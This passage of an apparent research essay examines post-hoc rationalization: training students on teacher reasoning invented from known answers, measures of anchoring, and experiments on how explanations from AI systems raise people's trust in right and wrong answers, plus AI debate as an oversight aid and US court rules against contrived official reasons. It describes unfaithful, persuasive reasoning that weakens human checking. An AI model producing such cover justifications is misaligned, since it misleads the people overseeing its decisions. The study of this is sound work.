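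The researchers made the answer a choice between two letters and ended the teacher's text at the answer, to keep the student from learning to repeat the note. They also checked that the two halves had no questions, tasks or source records in common. These precautions are reasonable, but both halves drew on the same 11 software projects, so the student may have learned habits of those projects that wouldn't apply elsewhere. It could also have learned subtle patterns in how one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, worded the better options. Testing the trained student on the options alone would help rule this out.

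The experiment doesn't show that the written reasons caused the improvement, either. Pan and colleagues argue that a model trained directly on the right answers would memorize them without learning the judgment, but they don't report testing this. Their student model also learned from the right answers directly. They trained it to match the teacher's final choice, then to give the right answer after reasoning of its own. A comparison with direct fine-tuning on the same questions is essential because Mule and colleagues found that their research forecaster did better without written arguments.

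### Advice from the student

The trained student also advised another agent on 41 programming tasks it hadn't seen in training. The agent solved 14.6% of the tasks without advice, 33.7% with the student's advice, and 39.0% with advice that was always correct. The student picked the right direction at 77 of the 98 forks in these tasks.

The advice described the situation at each fork, the direction to avoid and the direction to take, but included none of the student's reasoning. The agent's success therefore shows that the student's choices were useful, but doesn't show whether the student's reasoning was.

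The comparison also exaggerates what the student contributed. Pan and colleagues had found the forks by studying earlier attempts at the same tasks, so the agent learned from the advice where the important decisions were, which nobody would know when starting a new task. The advice also included firm instructions to run tests and fix any failures before submitting. Either kind of help could have improved the results even if the student had chosen at random. Pan and colleagues didn't test advice from the untrained model. That test would have shown how much of the gain came from the student's better judgment.

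### How an invented derivation can teach

The teacher's reasoning is unfaithful because it presents the choice as a conclusion from the evidence, although the teacher knew the answer from the note. A faithful explanation would be "I chose this direction because I read in the note that it worked", which would be useless to a student who has no note.

The invented reasoning can teach something because the outcome determines which considerations the teacher writes down. Let *x* be everything the student can see, including the words written so far. According to *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a student that can't see the teacher's extra information does best, by the usual measure of error, when it matches the teacher's average over what the teacher might have been told. With two options, the probability it should give to a next word *w* is

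P(A wins | *x*) × P(*w* | *x*, teacher told A) + P(B wins | *x*) × P(*w* | *x*, teacher told B)

Suppose that in 70% of pairs like the laboratory's, the proposal that changes one thing at a time wins. A teacher who knows the winners will argue for that proposal 70% of the time and against it otherwise. A student that sees no other difference between the pairs will learn to argue for it 70% of the time too. Its arguments will reflect how often such proposals succeed, even though every argument it learned from was written to justify a known result. A consideration that favours winners and losers equally often will appear equally often on each side, so the student won't learn from it to prefer either.

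Direct fine-tuning on the winners would teach the same 70%, so this explains how the method can work but not why it would need reasons. Reasons might help by breaking a choice into considerations that apply to other tasks, but they might also teach the wrong ones, for instance if a teacher kept crediting cleaner data for wins that came from changing one thing at a time.

The formula also suggests how the student could become overconfident. When a teacher's explanation begins by arguing for A, the teacher has almost always been given A as the answer. The student therefore learns that text which starts by favouring A ends in A. After a few sentences in favour of A, a student that began with only a 70% lean towards it can produce an argument that expresses no doubt. Pan and colleagues' extra round of training may reduce this problem, because it trained the final choice on the student's own reasoning,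 including reasoning that had gone wrong.

### When a well-informed writer is a bad teacher

Giving a model the solution makes it better at the task. In *Overcoming Scaling Limits*, a small model that had started a mathematics problem badly recovered 37% of the time without help, 61% when given the final answer and 77% when given the full solution. But *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) found that models write shorter and more confident reasoning when they have more information about the answer. A student model that copies this style may stop expressing doubts that would have helped it reconsider.

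Students can even learn to refer to the hint. *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026) reports that some students wrote phrases such as "the given solution" during the test, when they saw only the question. Ending the teacher's text at a one-letter answer, as Pan and colleagues did, wouldn't prevent this, because such phrases can appear anywhere in the reasoning.

The most capable teacher is therefore not always the best one. In *VC-OPD* (2026), which trained models to answer questions about images, teachers given the answer or a full line of reasoning scored above 90 on the training questions. But students learned more from teachers given only a description of the relevant parts of the image. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) similarly found that the largest changes in a teacher's predictions didn't produce the largest gains in its student.

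*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of this research, explains that knowing the answer gives the teacher a better understanding of the problem, which a student can learn, but also a shortcut to that particular answer, which the student can't learn. One remedy is to see what the teacher writes when given the answer without the problem, and remove that from the lesson. Another is to give the teacher the criteria for a good answer instead of the answer, so that the teacher can approve several ways of reaching a good one.

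### Measuring the pull of a known answer

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured how strongly a known answer shapes the reasoning that a model writes for it. They call this influence "anchoring". If *Q* is the question, *A* the known answer and *R* the reasoning, they measure it in three ways:

- Lexical anchoring is the share of the answer's distinctive words that appear in the reasoning, not counting words already in the question.
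- Trajectory anchoring is how much seeing the answer reduces the model's uncertainty about each next word. It is the average of *H*(next word | *Q*, *R* so far) − *H*(next word | *Q*, *A*, *R* so far), where *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty.
- Probabilistic anchoring is how much easier the answer is to predict for someone who has read the reasoning as well as the question.

Good reasoning should also make its conclusion easier to predict, so a high score on the last measure suggests rationalization only when it is well above the score for reasoning that a model wrote without seeing the answer.

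Telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end slightly reduced lexical anchoring but increased trajectory anchoring, so the model mentioned the answer less while relying on it more. Peng and colleagues compare this to people who can't help thinking of a white bear after being told not to. They suggest that a model has to keep track of the answer to avoid it, but they didn't test that explanation directly.

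Their own remedy is to have the model write an outline first. The outline lists steps such as planning, inference and checking, and describes what each step does without giving its result, for example "calculate the ratio" instead of "calculate 0.5". The model then writes its reasoning from the outline. The table shows anchoring on a common scale, where lower is better. The last column gives Qwen3-8B's score on AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition, after training on each kind of reasoning.

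| Instructions to the writer | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic | AIME score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the known answer | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 | 33.3 |
| Don't reveal the answer until the end | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 | 35.0 |
| The same, in stronger terms | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 | 33.3 |
| Write an outline first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 40.0 |

Qwen3-8B scored 70.0% before any of this training. Learning from reasoning written backwards from the answer cut its score by more than half. Training a writer specifically to produce outlines raised the score to 44.2%, which recovers only about 30% of the loss. On a set of difficult science questions, the loss was smaller and the trained outline writer recovered most of it. The model scored 58.1% before training, 49.5% after ordinary backwards reasoning and 56.6% with the trained outline writer.

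Rationalization may not explain the whole drop in mathematics. The training questions came from a public chatbot site and, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge, included little competition-level mathematics. A model can lose skill by training on unrelated material. Separating the two causes would require training the same model on the same questions, with reasoning produced without access to the answers, and testing it on the same competition. The anchoring scores also come from a smaller model than the one that produced the training material, so the table doesn't prove that lower anchoring caused the better results.

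The remedy worked better on general chatbot questions. In a smaller experiment, training on reasoning from a strong model that hadn't seen the answers gave a score of 45.2 on the ArenaHard test. Training on explanations of known answers gave 44.0, adding outlines gave 48.2, and using a trained outline writer gave 55.1. Seeing the answer helped in this experiment only when the writer used an outline.

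Another model wrote the known answers in this study, whereas those in Taste-Bench recorded which direction had worked. A recorded outcome can give the writer of an explanation new information to add, but a model's response can only pass on what that model had already learned, including its mistakes. If the laboratory trains its system on written reasons, it should therefore take the winners from completed experiments, not from the system's own picks, and compare the result with a system trained on the winners alone.

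## When reasons raise trust without improving the decision

Most people who hear a rationale use it to decide how far to trust the choice, without looking for flaws in the reasoning. If the decider can find respectable reasons for anything, those reasons are no evidence of whether the choice is right, but the audience may trust it more anyway. A demand for reasons can then do harm even if it changes no decisions, because people accept decisions they would otherwise have checked.

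The earlier calculation, in which an audience ended up 13 points too confident, used invented numbers. To find out how real audiences behave, researchers have to record both whether each decision was right and whether people accepted it.

### Respectable reasons for biased choices

Bias is easy to hide when several criteria are legitimate and nobody has settled how much each one counts. In *Casuistry and Social Category Bias*, Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004) report six studies of hiring and college admissions in which a candidate's gender or race influenced people's choices. Participants justified these choices by inflating the value of whatever qualifications their preferred candidate had. According to Norton and colleagues, this let them seem unbiased to themselves and others.

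A small example with invented numbers shows why such reasons are hard to challenge. Suppose one candidate scores 8 for education and 4 for experience, and another scores 4 and 8. An employer gives education a weight of *w*, so that each candidate's total is

*w* × education + (1 − *w*) × experience

If *w* is the weight on education, the candidate with more education wins when *w* is above 0.5, and the one with more experience wins when it is below. An employer who prefers men can set *w* to 0.6 when the man has more education and 0.4 when he has more experience. Both weights are reasonable, and each decision follows from the weight she states. Someone who sees only one decision can't detect the bias, however carefully they check her argument.

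Asking for the reasons earlier may not help. In *Mixed Motives and Racial Bias*, Norton, Sommers and colleagues (2006) found that participants' levels of prejudice predicted both which candidate they chose and how they justified the choice. A second study indicated that people also formed these justifications while evaluating the candidates, not only afterwards. Similarly, in the lawsuit experiments by Simon and colleagues, the arguments for one side came to look stronger before anyone gave a verdict. An employer who changes how much weight she gives each criterion as she reads the applications can sincerely say that she considered her reasons before choosing.

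The remedy is to decide how much each qualification matters before seeing the candidates. In a 2005 study, Uhlmann and Cohen asked people to evaluate a man or a woman for the job of police chief. Some applicants were streetwise but had little formal education, and others were well educated but not streetwise. People treated whichever qualifications the man had as more important for the job, though they didn't rate those qualifications higher than those of a woman with the same record. When people had to commit to hiring criteria before learning the applicant's gender, the discrimination disappeared.

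This is good evidence that the shifting criteria helped cause the biased choices rather than just justifying them afterwards. Fixing the weights in advance also works when nobody knows the employer's real motives, because the weights stay the same whichever candidate she prefers. She could still favour a candidate by giving him higher scores, or by choosing weights to suit someone she expects to apply. If her intuition responds to something useful that the criteria omit, fixing them in advance will exclude it.

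### When more trust is an improvement

The hiring studies concern the people who give reasons. Research on AI advice can provide more evidence about the people who receive them, because experimenters can choose questions with known answers and count how often people accept right and wrong advice.

The earlier formula for a justification test with only two options also works here, with people's acceptance in place of a pass. Let *a* be the share of the AI's answers that are right, *r* the share of its right answers that people accept, and *m* the share of its wrong answers that they accept. The people's accuracy is then

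*ar* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *m*)

An explanation that is pure cover raises *r* and *m* by the same amount, *d*. Accuracy changes by

*ad* − (1 − *a*)*d* = (2*a* − 1)*d*

This is positive whenever the AI is right more than half the time. People can therefore make better decisions after hearing worthless reasons, because the reasons persuade them to defer to an adviser they had trusted too little.

In many early studies that seemed to favour explanations, the explanations may have helped only by making people trust the AI more. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) compared eight of these studies and found that none had shown people and an AI doing better together than the AI did alone. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with an AI that explained its predictions, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time.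 They might have done better by accepting every prediction without reading the explanations.

The head of the laboratory is in a similar position if the system usually picks the better experiment. Its reasons might improve her decisions by making her overrule it less often, but its track record would be a better basis for deferring to it. Reasons add something of their own only if they raise *r* by more than *m*.

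### Advice with and without an explanation

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that always following the AI would not improve their accuracy. They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, doing the same for book reviews, and answering multiple-choice logic questions from a law school admission test. Everyone who had AI help saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation.

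For the reviews, most of the explanations highlighted the words that appeared to have influenced the AI, in an attempt to show faithfully how it had decided. For the logic questions, the researchers condensed explanations of the right answers from a preparation book and wrote short arguments for the wrong ones themselves, so people could not learn from these explanations how the AI had reached its recommendation.

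Neither kind of explanation made people more accurate overall than the AI's recommendation and confidence alone. On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time working alone, 89% with the recommendation and confidence, and 88% when the AI also explained its prediction. That last difference could be due to chance, as could the differences on the other tasks. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so the two effects roughly cancelled out.

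On the book reviews, however, people did about 5% better when the AI was wrong if they saw an explanation of its prediction rather than its confidence alone. Bansal and colleagues suggest that people could easily spot most of the AI's mistakes on this task, and may have learned to rely on it less after seeing some obvious ones.

If people accept bad advice because checking it is too much trouble, making it easier to check should lead them to accept less of it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this with mazes. Participants had to say which of four exits a path led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The explanation was a highlighted path to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted path went through a wall.

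In the first study, 340 people worked on small, medium or large mazes. With highlighting, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions in the large mazes, where finding the way without help took much more effort than following a coloured line, and their accuracy rose too. Highlighting made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions in the small and medium mazes.

The researchers then gave other participants the same information as a written list of directions, such as "left, up, right". People accepted wrong suggestions more often with these lists than with the highlighted paths, and about as often as with no explanation. In another test, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion, but that is too few people to show that the rate would stay at zero. People were also more careful when a right answer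 earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

No real AI produced the suggestions, so the highlighted paths could not have been faithful accounts of how an AI decided. The paths helped because people could see when one went through a wall. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right, and that earlier explanations had often failed because checking them took about as much effort as doing the original task.

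But the experiment was designed so that every wrong suggestion came with a visible fault, such as a path through a wall. The laboratory system's case for A could be wrong about the importance of data errors without containing any fault that obvious.

### Answers and reasoning from language models

Language models usually explain their answers without being asked. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of these explanations in a preregistered experiment with 308 people. Participants answered difficult questions with help from "Theta", a fictional model whose responses the researchers had prepared using real models. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with links to sources. They defined an explanation as details that support an answer, whether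 or not these reflect how the model reached it.

Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Links to sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, but they reduced reliance on wrong ones.

People were also less likely to accept a wrong answer when the explanation contradicted itself. Only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did, so looking for contradictions would have missed most of the wrong answers. A source lets people check an answer against something the model didn't write, but with an explanation they often have to trust the model for the supporting facts too.

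*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared several kinds of explanation for answers that people couldn't easily check. High school graduates each judged eight answers by the model DeepSeek R1 to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very demanding Indian engineering entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

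Five groups of 25 people saw different material. The first saw only R1's answers. The second also saw the full chain of thought that R1 wrote before answering, and the third saw a summary of it. The fourth saw an argument for the answer, and the fifth saw arguments for and against it. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote these arguments, so they were not R1's own reasons.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Judgments that were correct (%) |
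|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 | 53.8 |
| Full chain of thought | 75.0 | 54.0 | 60.4 |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 66.0 | 51.0 | 56.2 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 | 58.3 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 60.4 |

Palod and colleagues describe chains of thought and one-sided arguments as "persuasive but not informative", but their figures don't fully support this. If the one-sided argument had persuaded people without informing them, their acceptance of right and wrong answers would have risen by about the same amount. Instead, it rose by 13.6 points for right answers and 3.8 for wrong ones. With the full chain of thought, it rose by 14.6 points for right answers and didn't rise for wrong ones.

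Palod and colleagues also measure "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was 47.3% for people who saw only the answer, 43.9% with the one-sided argument, 41.9% with the chain of thought and 40.9% with arguments on both sides. So every kind of explanation lowered false trust, although they claim that only the two-sided kind did.

All these differences are uncertain. Each acceptance rate is based on about 100 judgments, so two rates would have to differ by roughly 14 points before the difference was unlikely to be due to chance, and the researchers report no significance tests for these results. The study is too small to rank the kinds of explanation, but it gives little support to the view that unfaithful arguments can only mislead.

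People rated the one-sided argument, which a different model wrote, as helpful for understanding how R1 had reached its answer 83.0% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the chain of thought R1 wrote before answering. The chain of thought may itself be unfaithful, but the argument had no connection with R1's decision process. People can get some help from such an argument in judging an answer and still be badly mistaken about how the model reached it.

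A feeling of understanding was also a poor sign of good judgment. When people found the chain of thought helpful, they accepted 86.7% of answers, and 55.8% of their judgments were correct. When they didn't, they accepted 35.6% of answers, and 66.7% of their judgments were correct. The two cases involved different problems, so this doesn't prove that finding an explanation helpful made people less accurate.

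The one-sided argument seemed to help more when people could follow the problem. Among people who thought they might solve a problem with more time, 47.4% of judgments were correct without an explanation and 61.0% with the argument. Among those who said they couldn't solve it, the figures were 46.7% and 51.2%. These groups are smaller still, but the pattern fits the idea that an argument helps mainly people who can check some of it.

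### Faults that readers miss

Even readers who try to check an argument will find some faults more easily than others. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people a picture and a description of one social situation, along with a model's reasoning about whether someone's behaviour was acceptable. The participants then said whether the reasoning contained an error. The researchers had left some of the reasoning intact and altered the rest by removing an important step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail.

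People reported an error 69.0% of the time when the reasoning contained a contradiction and 66.3% when it contained an invented detail, but only 39.4% when a step was missing. They reported errors in 15.5% of the sound reasoning. Trust also dropped least when a step was missing. On a 7-point scale, it averaged 3.23 for sound reasoning, 2.86 when a step was missing, 2.33 for contradictions and 2.22 for invented details.

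This seriously weakens any check on a post-hoc case, because such a case can mislead by omission alone. Park and colleagues also found that missing steps were the most common fault in models' unaltered reasoning. The researchers had also asked people directly whether there was an error. Someone who reads an explanation for her own purposes may not ask herself that question.

Compared with neutral wording, confident phrases such as "without doubt" lowered people's odds of reporting an error by about 39%, but had almost no effect on their stated trust or agreement. Measuring only stated trust in the reasoning would not have revealed this effect.

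People who agreed with the model's verdict tended to report fewer errors. Agreement may have made them less critical, or noticing an error may have made them disagree. Everyone saw some reasoning, so the experiment can't show whether people trust a verdict more when it comes with reasoning.

### Hearing the other side

Having someone else supply what is missing can expose an omission. In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw arguments on both sides accepted 46.9% of wrong answers, the lowest share in any group and 7.3 points below the group that saw only answers. They also accepted more right answers than that group. A real check should produce this pattern, but the difference for wrong answers could be due to chance.

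Bansal and colleagues had tried something similar, showing some participants explanations for the AI's two most likely answers instead of only the first. In a pilot study, the second explanation made people less likely to follow wrong recommendations, but they also benefited less when the AI was right. In the main experiments, overall accuracy was about the same with one explanation as with two. The researchers also tried showing the second explanation only when the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in doubtful cases, but doubting a recommendation helps only if the person also finds the right answer, and participants' accuracy didn't improve significantly.

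In debate experiments, two language models argue against each other in front of a judge. Researchers usually assign each model an answer to defend, so its arguments are not its reasons for holding a view. If judges do better after hearing the debate, they are learning from arguments that nobody offers as a faithful account of a decision.

In a 2024 study by Khan and colleagues, judges answered questions about stories they hadn't read, while debaters had the full text. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without help. For language models acting as judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. Judges could see which of the debaters' quotations from the story were genuine, so they didn't have to take every claim on trust.

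In the same year, Kenton and colleagues compared debate with a single advocate, using weaker language models as judges and a wider range of tasks. When the researchers assigned the single advocate a right or wrong answer at random, judges did better with debate on every task. When the models could choose which answer to defend, judges still accepted wrong answers less often with debate than with a single advocate.

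Debate was less impressive when compared with no help at all. It improved judges' accuracy on questions about texts that only the debaters could see, but results were mixed on tasks such as mathematics and coding, where the judge had the same information as the debaters. These judges were models, so people might respond differently. Still, debate seems most useful when the debaters know something the judge doesn't and each has a motive to reveal what the other leaves out.

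The choice between experiments A and B only partly fits this description. A debater may know of an earlier project in which cleaner data made no difference, and would have a reason to mention it when arguing for B. But neither debater knows how the experiments will turn out. If the head of the laboratory already has the relevant facts, a second advocate may give her another persuasive case without helping her choose better.

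### Turning a case into a check

The strongest evidence supports making claims easy to verify. In the maze experiments, information reduced errors when it was shown as a highlighted path but not when it was given as a list of directions. Kim and colleagues found that sources made people less likely to accept wrong answers, while explanations made them more likely to. The system's claim that data errors limit accuracy is therefore of little use to the head of the laboratory until it comes with something she can inspect. The system might list 50 examples that it considers mislabelled, which a colleague could check in an afternoon. If most of the labels turn out to be right, the case for A is much weaker, regardless of what produced the pick.

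Verification alone wouldn't catch the employer who changed her weights, because everything she said about the candidates was true. The same problem arises if the system praises A this month for being cheap and an expensive experiment next month for being ambitious. The head of the laboratory can prevent this by deciding how much cost, speed and likely gain should count before she sees the proposals. But she may then reject a good pick whose merits don't fit her criteria.

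An opposing advocate is the least certain of these remedies, since its benefit has varied with the task and two explanations did no better than one in the largest experiments on people. It is most worth trying when the main danger is a missing fact, because readers are bad at noticing missing facts themselves. The head of the laboratory has no reason to trust the pick more after reading the system's case if the case makes no checkable claims, the system's criteria can change from one pick to the next, and nobody argues for B.

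## Legal rules against reasons supplied afterwards

A government agency can make a decision first and have its lawyers find a justification once somebody sues. American courts sometimes refuse to consider such a justification, however good it is, because the agency offered it too late or because it wasn't the real reason.

### Grounds the agency gave when it acted

The rule against late reasons comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's 1943 decision in *Securities Comm'n v. Chenery Corp*. A holding company's managers bought shares in it while it was reorganizing under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC ordered them to give up the shares at cost plus 4% interest, because it believed the courts' existing rules of fairness required this. The Supreme Court found that those rules did not support the order. The SEC might have justified the order with findings of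 its own about protecting investors, but it hadn't made any. The U.S. Supreme Court (1943) therefore sent the case back and held that it could uphold an agency's order only on the grounds the agency had used when it acted.

Courts are stricter with agencies than with Congress or lower courts. Stack (2007), in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, points out that the Supreme Court regularly upholds laws on grounds that Congress never stated, and that an appeals court may affirm a judgment even if the lower court gave the wrong reasons for it. Any sound argument for the result is enough in those cases, whereas *Chenery* also requires that the agency relied on that argument.

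The Court applied the rule in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of University of California* (2020). The DACA immigration program let people who came to the United States as children apply for a two-year reprieve from deportation, and about 700,000 had done so. In 2017, the acting head of the department, Elaine Duke, ended the program after the Attorney General advised that it was unlawful. Nine months later, her successor, Kirstjen Nielsen, wrote a memo with further reasons. The Court said Nielsen could either explain Duke's original reasoning more fully or make a new decision. She chose not to make a new decision, and her reasons bore little relationship to Duke's, so the Court refused to consider them.

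According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, the government had argued that the memo should count because a lower court had invited it and it gave the views of the official responsible for immigration policy. Justice Kavanaugh similarly argued in dissent that it made little sense to ignore an explanation from the head of the department and then send the case back for the department to explain itself.

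### A timely reason that wasn't the real one

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) concerned a reason that an official gave when he announced his decision. Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, wanted the 2020 census to ask about citizenship. He said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. But according to BloombergQuint's *Supreme Court Issues Mixed Decision on Census Question*, Chief Justice Roberts pointed to evidence that Ross had made up his mind long before the Justice Department sent its request, and had solicited the request himself.

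According to the law firm Gibson Dunn (2019), the Court rejected Ross's rationale as contrived although it was "reasonable and reasonably explained". *Chenery* alone would not have barred the rationale, because Ross gave it when he announced the decision. It was still post-hoc, since he had already made up his mind. Similarly, a language model can write out reasoning that appears before its answer even though the answer was already determined.

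The Court did not require officials to disclose every reason for a decision. In a passage reproduced in LexisNexis' *Ross' Rationale for Census Citizenship Question 'Contrived'* (2019), Roberts contrasts Ross's decision, for which the only stated reason seemed to be invented, with the typical case, in which an agency may have both stated and unstated reasons. An incomplete account may therefore be acceptable, although a wholly false one is not.

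Justice Breyer wrote separately that he would have ruled against Ross even if Ross's reason had been genuine, because the evidence indicated that the question would make the citizenship data less accurate. Justice Thomas objected in dissent that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate rationale. According to Mondaq's *Supreme Court Sends 2020 Census Citizenship Question Back*, he expected opponents of future decisions to make full use of this new approach.

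### What the two demands protect

In *Regents*, the Court argued mainly that if an agency states its reasons when it acts, the people affected can respond while it still matters, and they don't have to answer new reasons each time they refute the old ones. The rule also gives officials a motive to think before they act, since a good reason that occurs to them later won't count. This fits Tetlock and colleagues' finding that people think in more complex ways when they expect to justify a position they haven't yet taken.

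Allowing reasons supplied afterwards can also let officials avoid blame. An official who says that the law leaves her no choice presents an unpopular decision as somebody else's. If she can add policy reasons once the decision reaches court, she gets the benefit of having made a choice without having answered to the public for it. *Unbundling DACA and Unpacking Regents* (Eidelson, 2020) defends the Court's refusal to consider Nielsen's memo, though Eidelson co-wrote a brief for one of the groups that challenged the decision to end DACA.

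The case for requiring the true reason is that people can't usefully contest a false one. If Ross wanted the citizenship question for some other purpose, proving that the Voting Rights Act didn't require it would not have changed his mind, and nobody would have examined his real purpose. The Texas Tribune's *U.S. Supreme Court puts census citizenship question on hold* (2019) quotes Roberts's view that courts must demand a better explanation if their review is to be "more than an empty ritual".

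A court can tell from a document's date whether an agency gave a reason in time, but it is much harder to check whether that was the real reason. To show that it wasn't, challengers need evidence of what the official was thinking, and a more careful official than Ross would leave less of it.

### When the decision comes back

An agency that loses under either rule can usually try again. After the first *Chenery* decision, the SEC held a rehearing at which nobody offered new evidence, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Chenery Corp. v. Securities & Exchange Commission*. The SEC reaffirmed its order in 1945. In 1947, four years after its first decision, the U.S. Supreme Court observed that the SEC had "recast its rationale, and reached the same result", and upheld the order against the managers on these better reasons.

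Walters (2020), in *Why Proceduralism Won't Save Us from Trump*, warned people who welcomed the DACA ruling that they might be disappointed in the same way. The Court had only required the department to explain itself properly, and everyone in the case agreed that it could end the program.

There is little evidence on how often agencies change a decision after a court sends it back. Another post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog describes a case that went to a federal appeals court at least twice without anything changing. It also cites an old study by Schuck and Elliott, which found that agencies made major changes after 40% of remands (orders to reconsider) in cases from the 1980s. The post's author had expected a lower figure but found no recent data in a brief search. *The Supreme Court and Federal Administrative Agencies* examined every Supreme Court opinion from 1953 to 1990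 that reversed an agency's decision or sent it back. It found that how much the agency then changed its policy depended partly on how specific the opinion was and partly on what the agency had originally wanted.

If 40% is roughly right, remands often change decisions. But a changed decision isn't necessarily a better one, and an agency that repeats its decision may have been right the first time. Delay can also determine the outcome, whatever the reasons. SCOTUSblog noted that the census ruling left the government free to try again, but the ruling came on June 27, and the government had said it needed to finalize the questionnaire by the end of June. The census went ahead without the question.

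Counting remands also misses decisions that officials never make because they would have to defend them. In *Empty Reasons?*, Stiglitz (2025) studied a rule that required American contracting officials to give reasons for awarding certain government contracts above a set value without competition. He compared how contracts above and below that value changed when the rule took effect. The rule substantially increased the chance that officials opened a contract to competition, which was the law's purpose.

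This is probably the best evidence from outside the laboratory that having to give reasons changes what officials do. The requirement could work even if the reasons weren't faithful, because an official who had no respectable excuse, or didn't want to write one, could invite bids. But Stiglitz also found that sophisticated organizations arranged contracts around the threshold, and his secondary results suggest that officials awarded fewer contracts overall. More competition also doesn't prove that the government bought better goods.

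### Opinions that "won't write"

Judges have long claimed that writing an opinion can change their minds. *Formality, Procedure, and Judicial Behavior* (Liu, 2016) collects several such accounts. Patricia Wald, a federal appeals judge, wrote that it was not so unusual to switch an intended reason or even a result midway because "it just won't write". Richard Posner, another appeals judge, thought that reasoning that seems sound in the head may look half-baked on paper, when the writer starts to wonder how readers will react. These accounts rely on memory, and judges may remember the opinions they could not write as planned better than the weak ones they managed to finish.

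Liu tested the idea on judges in the Chinese province of Zhejiang. In one experiment, the judges read about a poor man who was taking his wife to hospital to give birth when his motorcycle hit somebody. The law required him to compensate the victim for a large loss of income, which he couldn't easily afford. Some judges ruled before writing their reasons, and the others wrote their reasons first. Of the 44 who ruled first, 14 awarded full compensation, compared with 24 of the 37 who wrote their reasons first. The judges who wrote their reasons first were also less confident in their rulings (56% against 69%).

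Another experiment, with 145 judges, measured bias more directly. In the case they read, a woman drove after three robbers and hit their motorcycle, and one of the robbers later died. The judges had to decide whether she had exceeded legitimate self-defence. Some also read that she was an official and that the stolen money was a bribe, which were irrelevant to the question.

| Procedure | Average sentence without the bribe (years) | Average sentence with the bribe (years) | Difference |
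|---|---|---|---|
| Ruled immediately | 0.74 | 2.04 | 1.30 |
| Wrote reasons first | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| Waited a minute first | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.33 |

Writing reasons first seems to have removed most of the bias, but so did waiting a minute. The benefit may therefore come from stopping to think rather than from writing. Each of the six groups had only about 24 judges, and the evidence that writing reduced the effect of the bribe fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Liu also didn't record what each judge would have decided before writing, so we can't tell from the experiment whether anyone abandoned a ruling because they couldn't justify it in writing.

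In a third case, a thief's earlier conviction was a legitimate reason for a longer sentence, and it added roughly a year whichever procedure the judges followed. This suggests that writing and waiting made them ignore the irrelevant fact but not relevant ones.

The published version of this research, *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (Liu, 2018), adds an experiment in which judges delegated the writing of reasons, as many American judges do to their law clerks. Delegation reinforced the judges' biases. A laboratory that had one model pick experiments and another write the justifications would be using the same arrangement.

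Writing reasons can also push judges towards results that are easier to justify in legal terms. *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* (Katz and Zamir, 2025) reports four preregistered experiments on cases where the formal rule conflicts with what seems fair. According to a summary in Bar-Ilan University's *Judicial Decision Making*, writing justifications led participants to follow the formal rule more closely and give less weight to fairness. In the motorcycle case, Liu treats full compensation as the better answer because the law required it. Someone who thinks the law was too harsh could say that giving reasons made judgment worse, as it did for the students who analysed why they liked a jam.

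Even a finished opinion may leave out what influenced the decision. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, gave 32 American federal judges 55 minutes to decide an appeal. Legally irrelevant facts about the defendant changed the rate at which judges upheld the conviction by 45%, while an earlier ruling on the same legal issue had no detectable effect. The reasons the judges wrote after deciding discussed the earlier ruling but never mentioned the defendant's character. The size of the effect is doubtful, because Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, found no effect of sympathy in a later experiment with 61 federal judges.

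Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, studied how judges defend biased rulings. In their experiments, Chinese judges interpreted legal standards to suit the result, drew different conclusions from the same facts, and found or denied causation as needed. These are ordinary parts of legal reasoning, so a reader of one opinion would have little reason to suspect bias.

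### Neutral reasons for removing a juror

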